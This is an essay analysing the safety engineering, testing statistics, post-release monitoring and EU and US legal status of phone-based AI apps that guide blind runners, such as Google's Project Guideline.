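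Running Gemma on the same phone can also interfere with the segmentation model, because Gemma heats the chip and uses memory bandwidth that the segmentation model needs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a way to limit such interference. Neural networks and safety software run on one computer, but the system divides the cache between them, reserves memory bandwidth and guarantees a maximum communication delay. Ordinary phone apps can't reserve hardware like this, but they can at least protect the steering by stopping Gemma when frames start arriving late.

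Frame selection saves time and heat, but it can also hide a hazard from the larger model. Google says that Gemma analyses only "high-entropy" frames, such as those with sudden changes in terrain or new obstacles, but doesn't say how the software identifies them. If the software looked for large changes in the picture, it would easily pick up a tree's shadow but might miss a metre-high bollard ten metres away, which covers about 0.1% of a 224-pixel picture. Sending Gemma a frame at least once a second, whatever the software selected, would limit how long a hazard could be kept from it, though the runner would still cover 3.3 metres between those frames.

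In its announcement, Google promises "ultra-low latency safety" and even "zero-latency" computing, but doesn't give the delay for either path. It also doesn't report the rates of misses or false alarms, the share of frames that Gemma analyses, or how the phone performs when hot. Google says it is working with blind and low-vision runners in Singapore through SG Enable, the country's disability agency, but doesn't report how many have run with the system, how far, or how often someone had to step in. The design is sensible, but nobody outside Google can judge how safe it is without these figures.

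Google is also testing glasses that stream pictures to the phone. They should give a wider and steadier view than a phone on the chest, but they add a wireless connection and another battery, either of which can fail during a run.

### Why stopping may not be safe

A backup controller needs somewhere safe to take the system. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can often stop, while an aeroplane can fly in circles. *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots* calls a robot passively safe if it can brake to a stop before an imminent collision.

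A phone can only warn a runner by playing a sound, and it depends on the runner to respond. In 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out during a turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a recorded voice said "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the student didn't wake. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. A runner is normally conscious but may still miss a "stop" in traffic noise, and the phone has no comparable system to stop the runner.

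The F-16 system can also handle its own faults more easily than a phone guiding a blind runner can. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. It must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a faulty sensor could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. Doing nothing is reasonable there because the pilot can usually still fly, but a blind runner whose phone does nothing keeps running at 3.3 metres a second without guidance.

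Stopping has risks too, especially with a cyclist close behind. A stricter robotics standard, "passive friendly safety", requires a robot to also leave others enough room to avoid it. A runner who stops suddenly in front of a cyclist could meet the ordinary standard and fail this one. A robot in an empty warehouse can stay stopped indefinitely, but a runner on a cycle path still has to get off it, perhaps without knowing which way the edge is.

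An app can sometimes let the runner stop more gently. If the last good picture showed fifteen clear metres, the phone can take 1.4 seconds to detect the failure and the runner will still have room to slow down at half the usual rate, but ten metres would be too short. An early warning of a problem such as heat is especially useful because the phone can prompt the runner to slow to a walk while it can still describe a safe place to stop.

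### A sound that shows the phone is working

Some failures leave the phone unable to say "stop". When Android closes the app or the headphones lose power, the runner hears nothing. If the app speaks only about hazards, the runner can't tell that silence from the silence of a clear path.

A continuous sound lets a user tell a system that has nothing to report from one that has failed. *Audio Guidance to Enable Vision-Impaired Individuals to Move Independently* (Burke, Sirotenko and colleagues, 2021) describes how an early version of Project Guideline used one. When the runner was on the line, the steering sound became quiet but stayed just audible, so complete silence could mean that the system had failed.

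This works only if the sound depends on the whole system working. A looped recording can keep playing after the camera or model has frozen, so each tick should play only if the app has a fresh result, for example one less than 0.2 seconds old. The sound should also play in both ears. In Burke and colleagues' design, drifting right makes the sound louder in the right ear, so a runner whose right earpiece has failed might hear almost nothing while running off the path.

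The ticks must be frequent enough for the runner to notice when they stop. If they come every half second and the phone fails just after one, the runner might wait through two missing ticks, or one second, before deciding that something is wrong. If responding then takes 0.87 seconds, as it does for a sound, the runner would travel 8.9 metres between the failure and stopping. Ticks every quarter of a second would cut that to 7.2 metres, but if each tick lasts a tenth of a second, they would fill 40% of the runner's listening time instead of 20%. People may also take longer to notice a missing sound than a new one, and no published trial has measured this in blind runners.

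Volume involves a similar compromise. A passing lorry will drown out a sound that is barely audible on a quiet path, and the runner may stop unnecessarily. Raising the volume as the surroundings get louder would help, but it would also mask more of the traffic the runner needs to hear.

A steady tick shows only that the software is running. It will continue as usual even if the model mistakes a kerb for the path.

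### Guides, canes and marked routes

A human guide can handle failures that the phone can't detect, and can physically hold the runner back. But the runner then depends on finding a partner who runs at the same pace and is free at the same times, and unassisted running is meant to remove that dependence. *RunPacer* adds that tethers and spoken cues can be uncomfortable and mentally tiring, and can limit a runner's autonomy. People who tried its vibration cues reported more autonomy than with spoken guidance, though they still ran with a guide.

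A guide who keeps their distance gives the runner more freedom but is less able to help if the system fails. In *How Project Guideline helped me run a half marathon independently*, Seremeti describes using sounds from a phone worn on the chest to follow a lead runner a few metres ahead. It was Seremeti's first time in years running without being tied to a dog or a guide. But a lead runner facing forwards may not notice that the phone has failed, and is too far away to grab the runner behind. The spotter Google required for Project Guideline could stay closer, though this would take away some of the feeling of running alone.

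A folding white cane carried on the belt is useful after a runner stops, though it can't protect them at full speed because they cover its reach in less than half a second. A runner who has learned the route may be able to use the cane to leave the path and walk home without help. It is light and needs no partner, so carrying it barely reduces the runner's independence.

A restricted route reduces what can go wrong. A wide, one-way path gives the runner more room to drift, and a familiar one makes it easier to find the edge after a stop. The runner can go without a partner, but only on suitable routes, which someone has to keep clear. That may suit regular training on a track better than running to a friend's house.

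Slowing down also helps. *Vision-based Wearable Steering Assistance for People with Impaired Vision in Jogging* (2024) tested a wearable guide on three blindfolded sighted people, who averaged 1.34 metres a second around a 400-metre track. The device's processing speed limited how fast they could go. At that pace, someone needs 2.7 metres to respond to "stop" instead of 8.2, which makes many more failures survivable. But that is about a brisk walk, and someone who wants to run may reasonably prefer a human guide.

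## Testing it before release and watching it afterwards

A blind runner deciding whether to run without a human guide needs to know how often the phone will give dangerous guidance. Developers usually start by testing on recorded video, which puts nobody at risk, and work up to runs with a blind person on a real path. The later tests are more realistic but slower and more expensive, so they cover fewer situations.

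### Recorded video

The developer plays footage of earlier runs to each new version of the app and compares the output with labels that people added by hand. The footage should play at its original speed on the phones the app supports, so that a late answer counts against the app. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) likewise defines reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out its response before a deadline.

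Average scores on such footage can overstate how well a model finds the line. Yang reported that Project Guideline's segmentation model reached 93% "mIoU" on its evaluation pictures. Developers usually calculate this by dividing the number of pixels that both the model and a human labeller marked as line by the number that either of them marked, then doing the same for the background and averaging the two results. Background fills most of the picture, so a model easily scores well on it. If the background scored 99%, a 93% average would mean the line scored 87%.

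Early in development, the model made its worst errors at the top of the picture, where the line is farthest away and covers few pixels. The runner will reach that part of the line next, but errors there have little effect on a score that counts pixels. The engineers measured the error in the top rows separately, picked out the frames where the model did badly and repeatedly trained it on those frames. This also improved its results on blurred frames and curved lines.

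Recorded video can't show how a runner would have responded to the app. If the app plays "left" when it should play "right", the person in the video carries on along the path and the next frame looks normal. A runner following the app would have turned towards the edge, and the camera would have shown a view that is rare in footage of people running on the line.

### A fixed set of hard cases

Yang's team also kept a small regression set, a fixed collection of labelled pictures for comparing each new model with earlier ones. It combined the most common scenes with the hardest, which included shadows of trees and people, fallen leaves, confusing road markings, sunlight reflecting off the line, sharp turns and steep slopes. The engineers wanted to make sure that better average accuracy didn't hide worse accuracy in one of these situations, as it could with the compressed model that missed bollards.

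This test is useful and takes little effort, but passing it doesn't show how often the system will fail in normal use. The set has far more hard scenes than a normal run, and it contains only problems that someone has already thought of. The test also becomes less reliable if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes, because the model may learn those pictures instead of learning to cope with leaves in general. They therefore need a second set that they rarely use. Yang reported that the system passed the regression test, but not how many pictures the test used or what counted as a pass.

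### Simulation and closed-loop tests

A simulator can produce scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film, such as a child running onto the path at dusk. Hawkey describes Project Guideline's simulator, which runs everything from the models to the sounds in a virtual environment. The engineers wrote the core program to run reproducibly in different settings, so they can repeat a failure as often as they like while they look for its cause. Google released the simulator with the code, so outsiders can use it.

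A model that copes with computer-generated glare may still fail in real glare. The risk is greater if similar software also produced the training pictures, because the model may have learned how that software draws things. Yang's team considered their computer-generated pictures lower in quality than their filmed ones, which they used for the last stage of training. A simulator on a desktop computer also can't show what happens when a phone gets hot.

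Simulators are most valuable for closed-loop tests, in which the system's outputs change what happens next. A simulated runner responds to the cues, and the camera view changes to match. These tests can reveal problems that don't appear in any single frame. For example, if an app plays a tone whenever the runner is off the line, the runner may cross the line at ten degrees each time. With the 1.09-second delay estimated earlier for a tone, the runner gets 62 cm past the line before turning back, then crosses it again and goes 62 cm past on the other side. The runner weaves down the path even though every tone is correct, and a longer delay makes each swing wider.

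In Kuribayashi and colleagues' closed-loop test, the best model completed half the simulated routes, and models that scored well on recorded scenes didn't always do well in the simulation. The researchers added random errors to the walker's position and heading, but the walker turned instructions into movement by a fixed rule. A harder test would draw a different reaction time for each instruction from the wide spread that Ohn-Bar and colleagues measured. It would also make some simulated runners mishear "left", or ignore a real "stop" after two false ones. The result would still depend on assumptions about people, and those reaction times were measured in walkers, not runners.

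### Accompanied trials

Only a trial with blind runners can test those assumptions. It makes sense to begin on a quiet track with a tether, then move to a real path with a sighted spotter within reach. The researchers should count every time the spotter steps in, and record the pictures, the cues and their timing to find out why. Hawkey mentions tests around the world and a demonstration during the opening ceremony of the Tokyo Paralympics, but not how many hours people ran or how often someone had to intervene.

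A spotter makes the trial safer but its results harder to interpret. If the spotter grabs the runner's arm, nobody will know whether the phone was about to say "stop", but the runner may get hurt if the spotter waits to find out. Runners may also behave differently with someone beside them, and people who volunteer for a trial are probably more confident with technology than later users.

Trials are also short. If 20 runners each complete ten hours without a dangerous instruction, those 200 hours still can't rule out a rate of one dangerous instruction every 67 hours.

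### One failed frame every ten seconds

A phone processing 20 frames a second gets through 72,000 in an hour, so counting frames can look like a way round this problem. Yang's 99.5% "frame success rate" is based on such a count. At that speed, it means an average of one failed frame every ten seconds, or 150 in a 25-minute run.

How much this matters depends on how the failures are arranged:

| Arrangement of the 150 failed frames | Length of each gap | Distance at 3.3 m/s |
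|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.05 s | 17 cm |
| Five groups of 30 | 1.5 s | 5 m |
| One group of 150 | 7.5 s | 25 m |

The success rate is 99.5% in every row. As with false alarms, filtering removes single bad frames much more easily than groups of them. A filter might bridge a gap of 1.5 seconds if the path is straight. But over a gap of 25 metres, the runner has either no guidance or wrong guidance that is consistent enough to pass the filter. Low sun or a stretch of fallen leaves could cause a gap that long.

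Yang didn't define a successful frame or say whether the figure describes the model's output before filtering or the final cues, where the same rate would be far more serious. A developer could avoid this confusion by publishing the number of gaps longer than half a second per hour of running, and the length of the longest gap.

### How many clean hours it takes

If dangerous instructions come at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of getting none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate so high that such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore where

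e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that dangerous instructions come less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs 30,000 hours without one, by the statistical rule of three. A hundred runners who each run three hours a week would take 100 weeks to reach that total.

One dangerous instruction during the test raises the required testing time to about 47,400 hours, or 158 weeks. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If it gives a dangerous instruction once every 20,000 hours on average, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without one. Even at one in 100,000 hours, its chance is 74%.

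One dangerous instruction in 10,000 hours may not be good enough. Someone who runs three hours a week with the app would take about 64 years to run that long, but 10,000 such runners would get about 156 dangerous instructions a year between them.

Some failures are better measured per demand than per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate over time for a system that actively controls something, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when danger arises. A guidance app does both, so wrong steering cues should be measured over time and missed obstacles as a share of the obstacles encountered. By the same rule of three, detecting 3,000 obstacles in a row shows a miss rate below one in 1,000. Testers on a closed track could do that in 50 hours at one obstacle a minute, but the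 result would apply only to obstacles like those they used.

The calculation also assumes that spotters notice every failure. If they recognise only half of the dangerous instructions, 30,000 apparently clean hours show only that the failure rate is below one in 5,000, rather than below one in 10,000.

### The case against relying on tests, and the replies

The best-known argument about the limits of such testing appears in Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper on aircraft software, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The two NASA researchers considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing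 could measure reliability at that level.

Their conclusion applies to failure rates below one in ten million hours. A target of one in 10,000 hours falls in the range they call moderate, where testing is slow but possible. The maker of a running app therefore can't use their paper as a reason not to measure the app's failure rate.

Their objections to shortcuts do apply here. One shortcut is to plot how a program improves as engineers remove bugs, then extend the trend. In one experiment, removing five bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. On that trend, engineers would have to find the 23rd bug to reach the aircraft standard, and finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time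 between failures less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear.

Another shortcut is to build two systems and multiply their failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. So if a phone runs two models, as it does with Google's Running Guide agent, the developer has to measure how often both fail at once.

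Littlewood and Strigini agreed with Butler and Finelli about the limits of testing, and asked whether other evidence could make up for them. A good development process helps only a little. If a company's methods have produced eight successful products out of eight, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will succeed is 9/10. Adding a long failure-free test strengthens the case, but not dramatically. For someone with no prior opinion about the software, 30,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 30,000.

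They also argue that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk where people doing the same job make many mistakes, as in some surgery. Human running guides make mistakes too, so researchers should record guided runs in the same way as runs with the phone. Without that comparison, they could reject an app that is safer than a human guide or approve one that is more dangerous.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the highest safety level. But the standard acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

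Hours of running aren't independent of one another. A hundred people who run the same sunny loop for two years will produce 30,000 hours of data about very few situations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a cautious limit on the failure rate. But the calculation can't make up for conditions that were never tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, so a clean record on running tracks is little evidence that the program will be reliable on a canal path in winter.

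### What an update does to the count

The 30,000 hours apply to only one version of the app. If the developer replaces the model, the count, strictly speaking, goes back to zero. With 100 test runners and a new model every month, each version gets about 1,300 hours, which is only enough to show that dangerous instructions come less than once in about 430 hours.

Even when a new version of the software is probably better, the old version's record is useful only if the developer has separate evidence that the new one is no worse (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*). If there is a 10% chance that an update has pushed the failure rate above the target, even a million failure-free hours with the old version can't give 95% confidence that the new one meets it.

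Even a small repair can be unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit on how much harm the fault does, and that only a long period of running without failures can show otherwise. This is a particular problem with neural networks, because training a model on more pictures of leaves can change any of its weights, and so its answers about bollards. The phone's manufacturer can also change a model's answers without the app developer's involvement, by updating the phone's image processing or NPU software.

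A sensible first check is to replay all recorded runs through both versions and examine the moments where their cues differ. A thousand hours of video might produce a few hundred such moments, which people could review in a few days. This can't prove that the new version is safe, since both versions could miss the same bollard, but it finds new mistakes much faster than waiting for runners to encounter them.

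### Finding errors after release

When an assistant runs on a server, every picture and answer passes through its maker's computers. If the model runs on the phone instead, the maker may receive little more than crash reports, which won't show that the app confidently steered a runner towards a bollard. The runner may not know about the error either.

Recording every run would provide the missing evidence but create a privacy problem. The camera films passers-by who haven't agreed to be filmed, and a record of someone's routes can reveal where they live and when they are out.

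The evidence also has to cover many combinations of software and hardware. Three versions of an app, ten phone models and four versions of the operating system make 120 combinations. If 30,000 failure-free hours are spread evenly among them, each has 250 hours, which is only enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 83 hours. Supporting fewer phones would make the evidence much stronger, but it would exclude people who can't afford those phones.

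Developers have several ways to learn about failures:

| | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in logs | Late frames, long gaps, sudden stops | Hazards that neither the phone nor the runner noticed | Privacy |
| Incident reports | Injuries and near misses | Errors the runner never learns about | Effort for the runner |
| Staged updates | Large new faults | Small increases in rare faults | Risk to the first users |

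An opt-in log can leave out pictures. The phone could continuously save the last 30 seconds of model outputs, cues and timings, and keep them only if the runner stops suddenly or presses a button. Thirty seconds of Guideline's coarse 65 by 65 grids would take up about two megabytes, at 15 frames a second and one byte per cell. These data would show that the phone was late or that the line disappeared, but not whether a bollard was there, so the app could ask the runner after each event whether to send the pictures too. People who agree may not be typical, and the log will contain few failures that didn't make the runner stop suddenly.

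Incident reports add the runner's own account, but calculating a failure rate also requires the total hours run and the share of incidents reported. Ten reports from 100,000 hours of running suggest one incident in 10,000 hours if runners report every incident, and one in 1,000 if they report only a tenth of them. An app could get runners to report more incidents by asking a short spoken question at the end of each run. It should also count total hours, which reveals much less about the runner than a map does.

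In a staged update, the developer sends the new version to a small group first and stops if problems appear. With 10,000 users, a 1% group would use the new version for about 300 hours a week in total. If the update caused a dangerous instruction every 100 hours, the group would get about three in the first week. But if it raised the rate from one every 10,000 hours to one every 1,000, the group would have a 74% chance of seeing none that week. Staging therefore limits the damage from a badly broken update but does little to detect a subtler problem.

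The first users should know that they are testing a new version and be able to go back to the old one. A phone could also test the update before using it, by running the new model on saved frames while the phone charges overnight. It would keep the frames and send the developer only the number of times the new model's output differed from the old one's. Testing both models during a run would be more realistic but would add heat and could delay the cues.

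### Who is liable in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product. It covers apps that a company supplies free of charge as part of a commercial activity, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside such activity.

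A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. Both matter if a blind runner collides with a bicycle that the app should have detected. The release of a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

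The injured runner normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is a neural network's output from two seconds before a fall. Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the runner shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

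Under these rules, a company that keeps no logs has less to disclose, but it also has less evidence to prove in court that the phone gave the "stop" warning in time. A log stored on the runner's phone could help either side without giving the company a record of every run.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if it controlled the software updates and the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. So a company that stops maintaining a guidance app may be liable when a change to the phone makes the app unsafe.

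A notice that the app may not work can't remove liability to an injured person. But a court must consider the instructions when deciding what safety people could expect. The court may reduce the compensation if the runner was partly at fault, for example by running without the spotter that the instructions required.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury, while the EU AI Act can require checks beforehand, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

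AI that is a component of a product is generally high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product both falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act and needs an assessment by an outside body. According to the introduction to the amending regulation, AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for "user assistance" or convenience doesn't qualify.

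A guidance app could fit either description. It has a safety function if its maker advertises it as preventing collisions. If the maker calls it a running assistant, the exclusion might apply, although the word "solely" should make that difficult for an app that gives "stop" warnings. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) worry that narrowing the definition further could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague and leaves no record of why, and a runner's phone could fail in the same way.

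A guidance app may not be high-risk even if it has a safety function. EU medical device law covers products intended to compensate for a disability, which could include a guidance app. But software that neither informs diagnosis or treatment nor monitors the body usually belongs in the lowest class of medical device and needs no outside assessment. The app would then probably fall outside the high-risk rules for products.

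Those rules won't apply until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### Mobility aids and wellness apps in the United States

In the United States, the app's legal status depends largely on its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the category "electronic vision aid" for devices that turn images of objects into sounds or touch for people with impaired vision. These devices belong to class I, the lowest-risk class, and normally need no FDA review before sale. Their manufacturers still have general duties, such as reporting deaths and serious injuries linked to the device. A phone app that guides blind runners seems to fit this category,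 though the FDA wrote it with dedicated devices in mind.

The FDA doesn't regulate low-risk wellness products, such as an app that counts steps to encourage exercise, as it does other medical devices. Guidance for blind runners is a poor fit for that policy, though a developer might prefer to call the product a fitness app. Its purpose is to compensate for impaired vision, and a wrong instruction can injure someone.

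So an app like this could probably go on sale in the United States or Europe without any outside body testing how often it gives dangerous instructions. The developer would still face lawsuits after an injury.

### What car standards offer a phone

Developers can borrow a method from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Engineers start from the harm they want to prevent, turn it into requirements for the model and its data, and build a documented argument that the evidence shows the requirements are met. The specification also covers what happens after release.

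The developer of a running app could start with a specific accident, such as a runner hitting a bollard. A runner needs 8.2 metres to respond to "stop", so the app might be required to detect a bollard at that distance in a stated share of approaches, in daylight, rain and dusk. That requirement determines which pictures the developer must collect and how many approaches to test. If there is no evidence that the app works at dusk, it shouldn't offer guidance then. This approach is more useful than measuring average accuracy, and a small company could do it.

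A related standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. It calls for engineers to look for conditions that can trigger such harm, such as the fallen leaves that confused Guideline's model.

The car standards fit phone apps less well where they depend on control of the hardware. A car manufacturer chooses the camera, the chip and the cooling, but an app developer doesn't. The developer could gain some of that control by supporting only a few tested phones and preventing the app from starting on others.

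The other difficulty is judging whether people can avoid harm when the system fails. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, rates a hazard partly by how easily the driver or others can avoid the harm. A blind runner may have no sign that anything is wrong, so a developer should assume the worst rating unless trials show otherwise.
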